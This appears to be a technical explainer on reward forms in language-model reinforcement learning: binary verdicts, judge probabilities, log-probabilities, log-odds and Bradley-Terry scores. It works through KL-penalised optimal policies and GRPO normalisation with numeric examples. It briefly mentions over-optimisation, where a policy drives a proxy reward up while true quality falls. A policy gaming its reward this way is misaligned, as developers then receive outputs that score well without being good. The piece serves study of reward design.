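# Binary, scalar and log-likelihood rewards: how the form of a reward model's output affects reinforcement learning

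## How a learned reward trains a model, and the forms the reward can take

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For some tasks, a short program can do the scoring by comparing a final answer with the answer key or running code against a set of tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) starts from the fact that many instructions cannot be checked this exactly. For those, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring.

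*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and optimise the language model against the ratings.

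The rating can be a 1 or a 0, a mark out of five, a number with no upper limit, a probability, or the logarithm of a probability. Any of these forms could represent much the same assessment of a response, but the training algorithm would have different numbers to work with.

The policy is the model being trained. A verifier is any check of whether an output is correct, by fixed rules or by a trained model. A language model that answers Yes or No about an output is also a reward model, usually called a "judge". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the ground truth reward, which defines what the developers want and which they often cannot write down, from the proxy reward that they use in its place. Verifiers and reward models supply proxy rewards. Training on a proxy reward assumes that raising it also raises the ground truth reward. Over-optimisation is training in which this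 assumption fails, so the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

### The training loop

A maths problem from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) can serve as the example throughout. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and instead takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for bundling. How much does he save? The paper includes a language model's attempt, which overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and arrives at $42. The bundle costs $16, so the right answer is $34.

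Suppose the policy generates four responses to this problem and only one reaches the correct answer, $34. A verifier gives that response a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct response is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make the correct response more probable and the wrong ones less probable. It repeats this with new prompts and responses, often for thousands of batches. The policy learns only from responses it produced, without any worked solutions.

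*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) writes the update in its simplest form:

θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σᵢ Zᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

- θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- x is the prompt, and y₁ to y_M are the M responses that the policy has sampled for it.
- π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response yᵢ. A response consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens.
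- ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the gradient: the direction in which to move the parameters so that yᵢ becomes more likely.
- Zᵢ is the weight of the response. A positive weight makes it more likely and a negative weight less likely.

The formula follows from trying to raise the expected reward. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all possible responses, where r is the reward. Its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x). There are too many possible responses to compute this sum directly, but ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, so the sum equals the average of r · ∇ log π over responses that the policy produces. A handful of samples is enough to estimate this average. The formula doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a program, a person or a model whose inner workings are hidden, provided that it does not depend on θ.

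In the example, the weight was the reward minus the average, a difference called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline such as the average makes the estimate less noisy, and it leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response in question. An average over the whole group includes the response's own reward, so some algorithms leave that reward out. The advantages in the example then become 1 and −1/3 instead of 0.75 and −0.25. Lambert shows that the two versions differ only by a constant factor. In both, the reward, and therefore its form, affects the policy only through the weights Zᵢ.

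Because a learned reward is a stand-in, developers often penalise the policy π for moving far from its starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, and maximise the expected reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's own responses. A response that has become ten times as likely as at the start contributes log 10, about 2.3, to that average. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL, so doubling every reward changes the balance exactly as halving β would. Lambert notes that many adaptations of the method to reasoning tasks with verifiable answers turn the penalty off.

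DeepSeek's GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) changes the weights by normalising rewards within a group. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets a weight of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If every response in a group receives the same reward, all the weights are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

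### One response in several forms of reward

The $42 solution to Tim's problem can receive a reward in each of the forms.

With a **binary verdict**, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. In this example, it is 0. A judge that outputs Yes or No gives the same kind of reward once a program has turned the word into a number.

A judge may include a rating on a scale in its assessment. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5". A lenient judge might well give that score to a solution with one error. If the update uses the score unchanged, the algorithm treats the difference between 2 and 3 as equal to the difference between 4 and 5, even if the judge's scores don't reflect equal differences in quality.

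**A Bradley-Terry score.** This is the standard form of reward in training from human preferences. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, gives each item a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a reward model on it, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They show it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person chose and the other of which the person rejected, and minimise the loss

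−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model gives the $42 solution a score of −14.5 and a correct solution −12.5, the difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that a human annotator prefers the correct one. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator did prefer the correct solution and 2.13 if the annotator chose the $42 solution. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

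The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, as Lambert points out. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the model can add a different constant for every prompt without affecting the loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *RLBFF* that a score such as −14.5 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

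**A verdict probability.** Instead of the word Yes or No, developers can use the probability p that the reward model gives to Yes. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of getting such a number. The first is a classifier, trained on correct and incorrect solutions to output a number between 0 and 1. It gave the incorrect $42 solution 0.999. The second is a language model trained to reason about the solution and then answer whether it is correct. It answered No, and averaging the probability of Yes over several sampled lines of reasoning gave 0.0015. The section on calibration below covers whether such probabilities match the facts. Zhang and colleagues designed the number for ranking finished solutions, but a training algorithm can also use it as a reward.

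The **log-odds of the verdict** is log p − log(1 − p). It is 0 at p = 0.5, positive when Yes is more likely than No, and unbounded in both directions. The classifier's 0.999 becomes +6.9 and the reasoning judge's 0.0015 becomes −6.5. When the judge is a language model, developers usually compute the log-odds as the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No. The two calculations agree when the probabilities of Yes and No sum to 1, which they nearly do for a judge that has learned to answer only Yes or No.

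Log-odds and Bradley-Terry scores are easy to confuse because they are in the same units. The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds that one response is preferred to another, whereas the log-odds of a verdict are the log-odds that a single response is good. If all four responses to Tim's problem were wrong, an accurate judge would give each negative log-odds, but the Bradley-Terry scores would show only which one an annotator would most likely prefer.

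### Three rewards that share the name "log-likelihood"

Papers use the terms "log-likelihood reward" and "log-probability reward" for three quantities, each computed by a different scorer. A result about one may not hold for the others.

The first is the log-probability of a judge's verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ask an evaluator model a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" and reward the policy with the logarithm of the probability of the desired reply. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum of these logarithms. The paper's abstract describes the reward as the evaluator's probability, but the formula uses the logarithm. For the $42 solution, the reasoning judge's probability of 0.0015 would give a reward of −6.5, and the classifier's 0.999 would give −0.001. When the probability p is close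 to 0, log p is nearly equal to the log-odds, but as p approaches 1, log p cannot exceed 0 while the log-odds keep growing.

The evaluator does the scoring and needs no answer key. Rentschler and Roberts use a frozen version and a live one. The frozen evaluator is either a separate model or a snapshot of the policy from before training, and it stays the same throughout. The live evaluator is the policy itself with its current parameters, so its standard of judgement changes during training.

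The second quantity is the log-probability that the policy assigns to a known correct answer, given the reasoning it has just written. *GeneralThinker* (2026) computes this by keeping the response up to the final answer, replacing that answer with the correct one, feeding the text back into the current policy, and adding up the log-probabilities of the correct answer's tokens. In Tim's case, the policy has already priced the bundle at $8 and is about to subtract $18 from $60, so the correct answer, "34", is an unlikely continuation. If the policy gives it a probability of 0.02, the reward is −3.9. After sound reasoning, the probability might be 0.9 and the reward −0.1.

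No separate reward model exists in this set-up. As Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, describe it, the method needs a reference answer for each prompt and one pass of the policy over that answer. It needs no verifier, and the policy does not even have to produce an answer of its own. But the scorer is the model in training, so the reward for one and the same piece of reasoning changes from step to step. It also breaks the condition attached to the derivation above, since the reward now depends on θ. The gradient gains a second term:

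∇J = average of [ log π(a | x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, z) ]

Here J is the expected reward, z the reasoning and a the known answer. The first term is the policy gradient, which makes reasoning more likely when it leads towards the answer. The second is supervised training on the answer, which makes the answer more likely after whatever reasoning the policy produced. The reward can therefore rise because the policy reasons better, or because it learns to output the known answer regardless of its reasoning.

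One variant of this reward drops the logarithm and uses the probability π(a | x, z). Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this equals the average binary reward the policy would get by sampling an answer after the same reasoning and checking it for an exact match. A second variant divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. Without this division, the sum over tokens grows with length and gives prompts with long answers more weight.

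The third quantity is the log-likelihood of the behaviour itself under a model of good behaviour. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this reward outside language, in a method called VIPER. A video model is first trained on videos of experts performing a task, learning to predict each frame from the frames before it. An agent then learns the task by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the log-likelihood that the video model assigns to the frames showing the agent's behaviour. The video model is separate from the agent and learns only from demonstrations, without verdicts or reference answers.

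A counterpart for Tim's problem would be a language model that is trained only on good solutions and scores the response word by word. This reward measures how typical a response is. The $42 solution could score rather well, since it reads like a correct solution apart from a few numbers.

### The label and the reward are separate choices

A reward model trained on Yes or No labels can produce rewards that aren't binary. Developers use the labels, which come from people or a data set, to build the reward model. They separately choose the form of the reward that the policy receives during training.

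| What people or data supply | What the scorer puts out | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect, for each solution | Probability of Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Yes or No, for each response and criterion | Log-odds of Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| A choice between two responses | Score without limits | Bradley-Terry models, as in Lambert |
| A reference answer | 1 or 0 | Exact-match checking |
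| A reference answer | Log-probability of that answer | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
| A question in words, no labels | Log-probability of Yes | Rentschler and Roberts |

Bradley-Terry models belong among these cases, though people seldom think of them that way. Each human label is a binary choice between two responses, but the trained model outputs a continuous reward. Some researchers base the label on correctness, training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Lambert counts the result as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model because the loss still compares two responses.

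Converting labels into a reward can also lose information. When annotators rate responses from 1 to 5, Lambert says the most common practice is to turn the ratings into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. A pair rated 5 and 2 then counts the same as a pair rated 5 and 4. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep the difference by subtracting a margin inside the loss, for instance 3 for a pair rated 5 and 2, so that the reward model had to score the two responses further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

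Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA deliberately combined binary labels with a continuous reward. They chose binary labels because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, especially when rating how concise a response is. They had a language model extract individual criteria from human annotators' written feedback, along with whether the response met each one fully, partly or not at all. They discarded the partial cases, 13.8% of the total, because the feedback didn't show whether "partly" meant 10% or 90%. They then trained a judge to predict Yes or No for whether a response met a given criterion. When they used the judge to train a policy, the reward was the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No.

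## What each form of reward keeps and discards

NVIDIA used the log-odds its judge assigned to Yes as the reward. It could instead have used the probability of Yes, or 1 for Yes and 0 for No. We can compare these rewards by working out which policy each would produce if training ran to completion. With a KL penalty, that policy has an exact formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, training with the penalty maximises

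J(π) = (average reward of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy with the highest J is the starting model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(reward / β):

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · exp(r / β) over all possible responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r = β · log(π*/π₀) + β · log Z. With this in place of r in J, the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

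J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π equals π*.

For any two responses to the same prompt, the formula implies

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) · exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula in reverse to recover the reward from π* and π₀, up to a constant for each prompt. So at a given β, two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by a constant within each prompt.

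Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy explored every possible response.

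Real training may never reach π*. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target that doesn't match what people want from failing to get close to the chosen target. The form of the reward determines the target. The KL penalty may matter less than one would expect from the formula, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. Group normalisation also changes the target, because it rescales the rewards differently for each prompt.

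### Putting each form into the formula

| Form of reward | Factor applied to the starting probability |
|---|---|
| Binary | exp(1/β) if accepted, 1 if rejected |
| Verdict probability, p | exp(p/β) |
| Log-probability of Yes, log p | p to the power 1/β |
| Log-odds of Yes | p/(1 − p) to the power 1/β |
| Bradley-Terry score, s | exp(s/β) |

A binary reward multiplies the overall odds of an accepted response by exp(1/β) and keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions to one another. If the starting model solves Tim's problem once in a thousand attempts, training with β = 1 raises its success rate only to 0.27%. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000 and the success rate reaches 96%. Korbak and colleagues also describe a stricter target for absolute requirements, such as that a chatbot must never curse. This target gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero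 and keeps all others in their original proportions. A binary reward approaches this target as β shrinks, but some rejected outputs remain possible at any β above zero.

The logarithm of p has a special status at β = 1, where the factor is simply p. Bayes' rule gives the same result for the probability of a response among those that the judge accepts:

P(y | Yes, x) = π₀(y | x) · p(x, y) / P(Yes | x)

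One could sample from this distribution without any training by drawing responses from the starting model, having the judge accept each one with probability p, and discarding the rest. Korbak and colleagues derive the result using the example of avoiding offensive text. They interpret the starting model as a prior, the reward as evidence, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way to approximate the posterior.

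In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that the reward must be log p if developers want a model that samples from the good responses. They allow for other values of the penalty β by raising p to the power 1/β in the target distribution. With β = 0.5, the factor becomes p², the probability that two independent verdicts would both be Yes.

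The argument depends on accepting that target. Developers might instead want the largest possible share of good responses for a given distance from the starting model. If p is accurate, that share is the average of p, so they should use p itself as the reward.

### Four responses under four rewards

Suppose the starting model has only four possible responses to a prompt, each with probability 0.25. A judge gives them verdict probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 1 and a threshold of 0.5 for the binary verdict, the formula gives these policies:

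| Reward | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.1 | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.109 | 0.06 |
| p | 0.333 | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.137 | 0.05 |
| log p | 0.382 | 0.347 | 0.232 | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Log-odds | 0.903 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 1.02 |

For log p, the four factors are the probabilities themselves, which sum to 2.59, so the best response has probability 0.99/2.59 = 0.382. For the log-odds, the factors are 99, 9, 1.5 and 0.11, so the best response ends up eleven times as likely as the second best, although the judge assigns both a high probability of being good.

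The log-odds row also applies to a Bradley-Terry score if each p is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to one fixed reference response. The score is then the log-odds plus a constant, which has no effect.

The last column shows that the same β can produce different amounts of change. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues needed a smaller coefficient with their log-based reward than with raw scores to reach the same KL. In the table, lowering β for reward p from 1 to about 0.44 gives the same KL as log p. The average p is then 0.840, against 0.834 for log p, so reward p does slightly better on the quantity it maximises. But the worst response then has a probability of 0.057, against 0.039 for log p. In this example, the choice between p and log p matters less than the choice of β.

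However, adjusting β cannot turn one form of reward into another. To make the best response eleven times as likely as the second best under reward p, as it is under the log-odds, β would have to fall to about 0.0375. The response with p = 0.6 would then have a probability of about 0.00003, compared with 0.014 under the log-odds.

### Degree and confidence

A binary verdict keeps only which side of the threshold p falls on. In the example, the response just above the threshold gets the same reward as the one with p close to 1. Raising p from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the response from no reward to the full reward, and raising it further to 0.99 adds nothing.

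This applies when the judge always gives its more probable answer. If a program instead samples the verdict, a response with p = 0.6 has a 60% chance of receiving a reward of 1, and the average reward is p. The best policy is then the same as if the reward were p itself. Sampling therefore keeps the judge's confidence on average but adds noise to each reward.

The verdict probability p, log p and the log-odds can each be computed from either of the others, so all three carry the same information. They differ in how strongly a change in p affects the policy. The next table gives the factor by which the probability of the higher-p response increases relative to that of the lower-p response, at β = 1.

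| Difference in p | Reward p | Reward log p | Log-odds reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10.1 |

When the reward is p, the probability that a response is good, differences between responses shrink near 0 and 1. A response with p = 1% is ten times as likely to be good as one with p = 0.1%, but its reward is only 0.009 higher. Kwiatkowski and colleagues make the same point about rewarding the probability of a known answer, and expect the policy to learn nothing from this reward if it starts with almost no chance of producing that answer. Taking the logarithm of p restores the differences near 0 but not those near 1.

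The log-odds preserve differences at both ends of the probability scale, which is only useful if the judge can tell 0.99 from 0.999. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can do so reliably, and argue that a person would see little difference between two such responses anyway. The classifier in Tim's example gave 0.999 to the incorrect $42 solution. If it gave a correct solution 0.9, training on the log-odds with β = 1 would multiply the ratio of the wrong solution's probability to the correct one's by 111, while training on log p would multiply it by 1.11.

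Log p is more vulnerable than p when the judge wrongly gives a correct solution a very low probability. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution 0.0015 and another response 0.9. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, optimizing log p would lower the correct solution's odds against the other response by a factor of 600, compared with about 2.5 for p. The choice of reward form therefore also determines which of the judge's errors do the most damage, and rare, very large errors are a particular concern when the score is unbounded.

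### The missing zero in a Bradley-Terry score

Adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies each response's exponential factor in the formula by exp(C(x)/β). Z is multiplied by the same amount, so the constant cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reward functions that differ only by such a constant have the same best policy. Preference data cannot determine the constant, but it doesn't affect the best policy when training uses a KL penalty.

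*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalises this reasoning into a test. Many reward functions may fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data. The data are sufficient for a given use if all of those reward functions would lead to the same result. By this test, preference data are sufficient for KL-penalised training on single responses, but not for deciding whether a response is good enough to show to a user.

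Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, study that failure in a system that generates several responses and returns the highest-scoring one. On a hard prompt, the system may return the least bad of many unacceptable responses. In their experiments, such failures more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

Their remedy is to let annotators reject every response on offer. They fit a model in which rejection is one more option with a score of its own, and subtract that score from the others. The result is

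R(x, y) = log P(annotator chooses y) − log P(annotator rejects all)

so a positive R means that an annotator would more probably accept the response than reject everything. The zero point can differ from prompt to prompt: people may tolerate small errors in a story that they would not accept in a factual answer. It also depends on keeping rejections as frequent in the training data as they were among the annotators. Rho and Lee warn that rebalancing the data would shift every score.

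Subtracting the rejection score would not change the best policy under a KL penalty, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same constant. If all four responses to Tim's problem are wrong, a Bradley-Terry score still moves the policy towards the least bad one, and so does log p. If p is 0.02 for one response and 0.01 for another, then at β = 1 a reward of log p doubles the first response's probability relative to the second. With p as the reward, that ratio rises by 1%, and with a binary reward the policy does not change.

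The constant does matter once developers apply a curve to the score. Suppose they pass Bradley-Terry scores through log σ to obtain something like log p. Tim's correct solution scored −12.5 and the $42 solution −14.5. With raw scores and β = 1, the correct solution gains by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4. Here is what happens if they first subtract a reference score and then take log σ:

| Reference score | Factor by which the correct solution gains |
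|---|---|
| −5 | 7.4 |
| −12.5 | 4.2 |
| −20 | 1.004 |

An arbitrary constant would thus decide whether the policy learns anything from the pair. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting r_ref, the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and using log σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. A response now counts as "good" if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, and the reward is the log-probability of that preference. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses fall below.

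### The scale of a Bradley-Terry score

The scale of the scores, which comes partly from the annotators, affects the policy because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With doubled scores and β = 1, the correct solution to Tim's problem would gain by a factor of 55 instead of 7.4.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who give limited attention to the differences between responses. If their attention is the same for every pair and they have no other biases, the fitted score is the true reward multiplied by their level of attention. Less attentive annotators disagree more often, which brings the scores closer together. In training, compressing the scores has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, even though the responses are no closer in quality.

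If attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no score that fits the preferences at all. For three responses A, B and C, the differences between their scores must satisfy

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that an exact Bradley-Terry score exists if and only if the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons add up to zero. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with log-odds of 1, the sum is 3, so no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. A developer can still fit scores to them, but those scores can't represent the cycle.

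Even a Bradley-Terry score that fits the comparisons perfectly may not measure quality. A consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats creates no cycles, so the score can reflect that preference and still fit the data well.

### Separate qualities and reasons

All of these rewards reduce a response to one number, so a low reward does not show whether the answer was wrong, the tone was rude or details were missing. Information can also be lost earlier, in the labels used to train the reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label for a preferred response does not record which quality made it preferred. If many preferred responses happen to be detailed and polite, the reward model may learn to reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant.

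NVIDIA's criteria restore some of this information. Wang and colleagues observe that the most popular comment is the funniest one in some Reddit forums but tends to be the most correct one on a mathematics forum. A judge that receives the criterion along with the response does not have to infer which of these qualities people had in mind. It still returns only one number per criterion, and the policy never receives the criterion.

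When developers add up rewards for several qualities, the form of the reward affects how the qualities trade off. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two responses on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each quality. The second has a 0.45 probability on one quality and 0.99 on the other.

Adding the log-odds gives the two responses the same reward, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 and 0.82 × 99). An excellent result on one quality fully compensates for a probable failure on the other. Adding log p multiplies the probabilities instead, giving 0.81 and 0.45, so at β = 1 the balanced response gains by a factor of 1.8 over the other. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both counts. They may not be independent, since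 a vague answer might be harmless for the same reason that it is unhelpful. In that case the judge would need to assess both qualities together.

### When a different form changes the best policy

The verdict probability p, log p and the log-odds all rank responses in the same order, as does any other increasing function of p. This might suggest that they all have the same best policy.

This is true when nothing, such as a KL penalty, stops the policy from always giving the response with the highest p. That response also has the highest log p and log-odds. A thresholded binary reward is different because it creates ties. In the four-response example, always giving the response with p = 0.6 would earn as much as always giving the one with p = 0.99.

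The claim fails when a policy's outcomes remain mixed. Compare a policy whose responses always have p = 0.5 with one whose responses have p = 1 half the time and p = 0.01 the other half:

| Policy | Average p | Average log p |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| Half at 1, half at 0.01 | 0.505 | −2.30 |

The mixed policy has a slightly higher average p but a much lower average log p, because falling from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers log p by 3.91, while rising from 0.5 to 1 raises it by only 0.69. Its average log-odds are higher, since log-odds are infinite at p = 1. Even if p rose only to 0.999, the gain of 6.9 in log-odds would exceed the loss of 4.6.

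A KL penalty is designed to keep the policy producing a mix of outcomes, which is why the rewards in the four-response example led to different policies. Under the penalty, two forms of reward have the same best policy for every possible set of responses only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, with β adjusted to match. Neither log p nor the log-odds is related to p in this way. Any two rewards that each take only two values are, provided both give accepted responses the higher value, so replacing 1 and 0 with another such pair changes only the scale.

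Outcomes can also stay mixed even without a penalty. Chance may affect the result in the agent's environment, or a model that uses the same parameters for many prompts may be unable to reach its best performance on all of them. Training may also end before the policy has settled.

For the log-probability of a known answer, mixed outcomes can come from the policy's own ignorance. Suppose a policy cannot distinguish between certain problems, of which 60% have the answer A and 40% the answer B. It gives A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The average probability of the correct answer is

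0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The average log-probability is

0.6 · log q + 0.4 · log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.6 and falls without limit as q approaches 1. Rewarding the probability teaches the policy to answer A every time. Rewarding the log-probability teaches it to answer A 60% of the time, in line with the facts. The second policy is less often right when it samples its answers (52% against 60%) but equally often right if it always gives its most probable answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the same tendency in trained models: those rewarded with log-probability keep some probability on all plausible answers, so when they are wrong, they are not confidently wrong.

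They also test a reward called JEPO, which averages the probability of the known answer over several lines of reasoning for one prompt before taking the logarithm. If one line of reasoning leads to the answer with probability 1 and another with probability 0.01, averaging the logarithms gives −2.30, while the logarithm of the average is −0.68. Two lines at 0.5 each would give −0.69 either way. Within a single prompt, JEPO therefore ranks policies in the same order as average probability does, and a policy loses little by trying a line of reasoning that fails. Across prompts the logarithm still applies, so a prompt on which every line of reasoning fails still brings a large penalty.

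## What happens to each form inside a training batch

The formula for the best policy describes the end of training. During training, each update uses only a few responses to each prompt, and GRPO rescales their rewards first. This rescaling often leaves nothing to learn from when rewards are binary, and it can turn trivial differences between continuous rewards into strong updates.

### Binary rewards after normalisation

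Suppose the policy attempts Tim's problem eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets a weight of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With seven successes and one failure, each success gets +0.38 and the failure −2.65. In general, if a share s of the group succeeds, the weights are

success: √((1 − s) / s)

failure: −√(s / (1 − s))

Mroueh (2025) derives these weights in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and notes that they make GRPO mostly reinforce successes on prompts where the policy usually fails, and mostly penalise failures on prompts where it usually succeeds.

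Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, a group with one success in eight would have 44% of the total weight of an evenly split group, but with the division it has 66%.

Because of normalisation, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the weights. Rewards of 10 and −10 therefore work exactly like 1 and 0, and neither the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score nor its scale affects the weights. Doubling every reward no longer has the same effect as halving β.

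### Uniform groups

For a success rate s and a group of G responses, the chance of a uniform group, in which all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing, is

s^G + (1 − s)^G

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 2.8% | almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

A group of attempts is equally likely to receive identical rewards at success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, but the lost signal matters more at 0.05. A policy loses little by learning nothing from a problem it nearly always solves, and it needs the signal most on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) adds that a KL penalty still applies when the rewards are identical. If every attempt fails, only this penalty acts on the policy, pulling it back towards its starting model, which may undo earlier progress.

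They measured how common such prompts are, using two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Model and problem set | Prompts with no success before training | After one pass of GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 7B, MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.5B, DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7B, DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Neither the larger model nor a full pass through the data reduced the share of uniform groups by much. However, a run can still learn when that share is high. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths in a run where 70% of steps had zero reward. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other steps. Another run earned zero reward on all 156 steps and learned nothing. Verma recommends logging the share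 of uniform groups, separated into all-right and all-wrong, because the average reward doesn't reveal it.

Developers can use larger groups, choose easier problems, or keep sampling until they find prompts with mixed results. VeriGate instead adds a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. If a group contains both right and wrong responses, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO with the binary reward. If all the responses are wrong, it credits each step with the sum of the process reward model's scores for that step and all later ones, then normalises these sums within the group.

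Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one on six maths benchmarks. These are averages of relative gains, and a small absolute gain is a large relative gain when the starting score is low. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

### Where repeated rounds of binary reward lead

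Mroueh works out what happens when GRPO with a KL penalty runs for many rounds on one prompt. The difference between the weight of a success and that of a failure is 1/√(s(1 − s)). Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

odds of success after a round = starting odds · exp( 1 / (β · √(s(1 − s) + ε)) )

Here s is the success rate after the previous round, the starting odds are the model's odds before any training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

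Without normalisation, one round multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 1, this raises a success rate of 0.1% only to 0.27%. With normalisation, the factor is about exp(2/β) when the success rate s is 0.5, and larger at every other success rate. With β still at 1 and ε at 0.00001, Mroueh's formula raises the same policy's success rate to almost 100% in one round.

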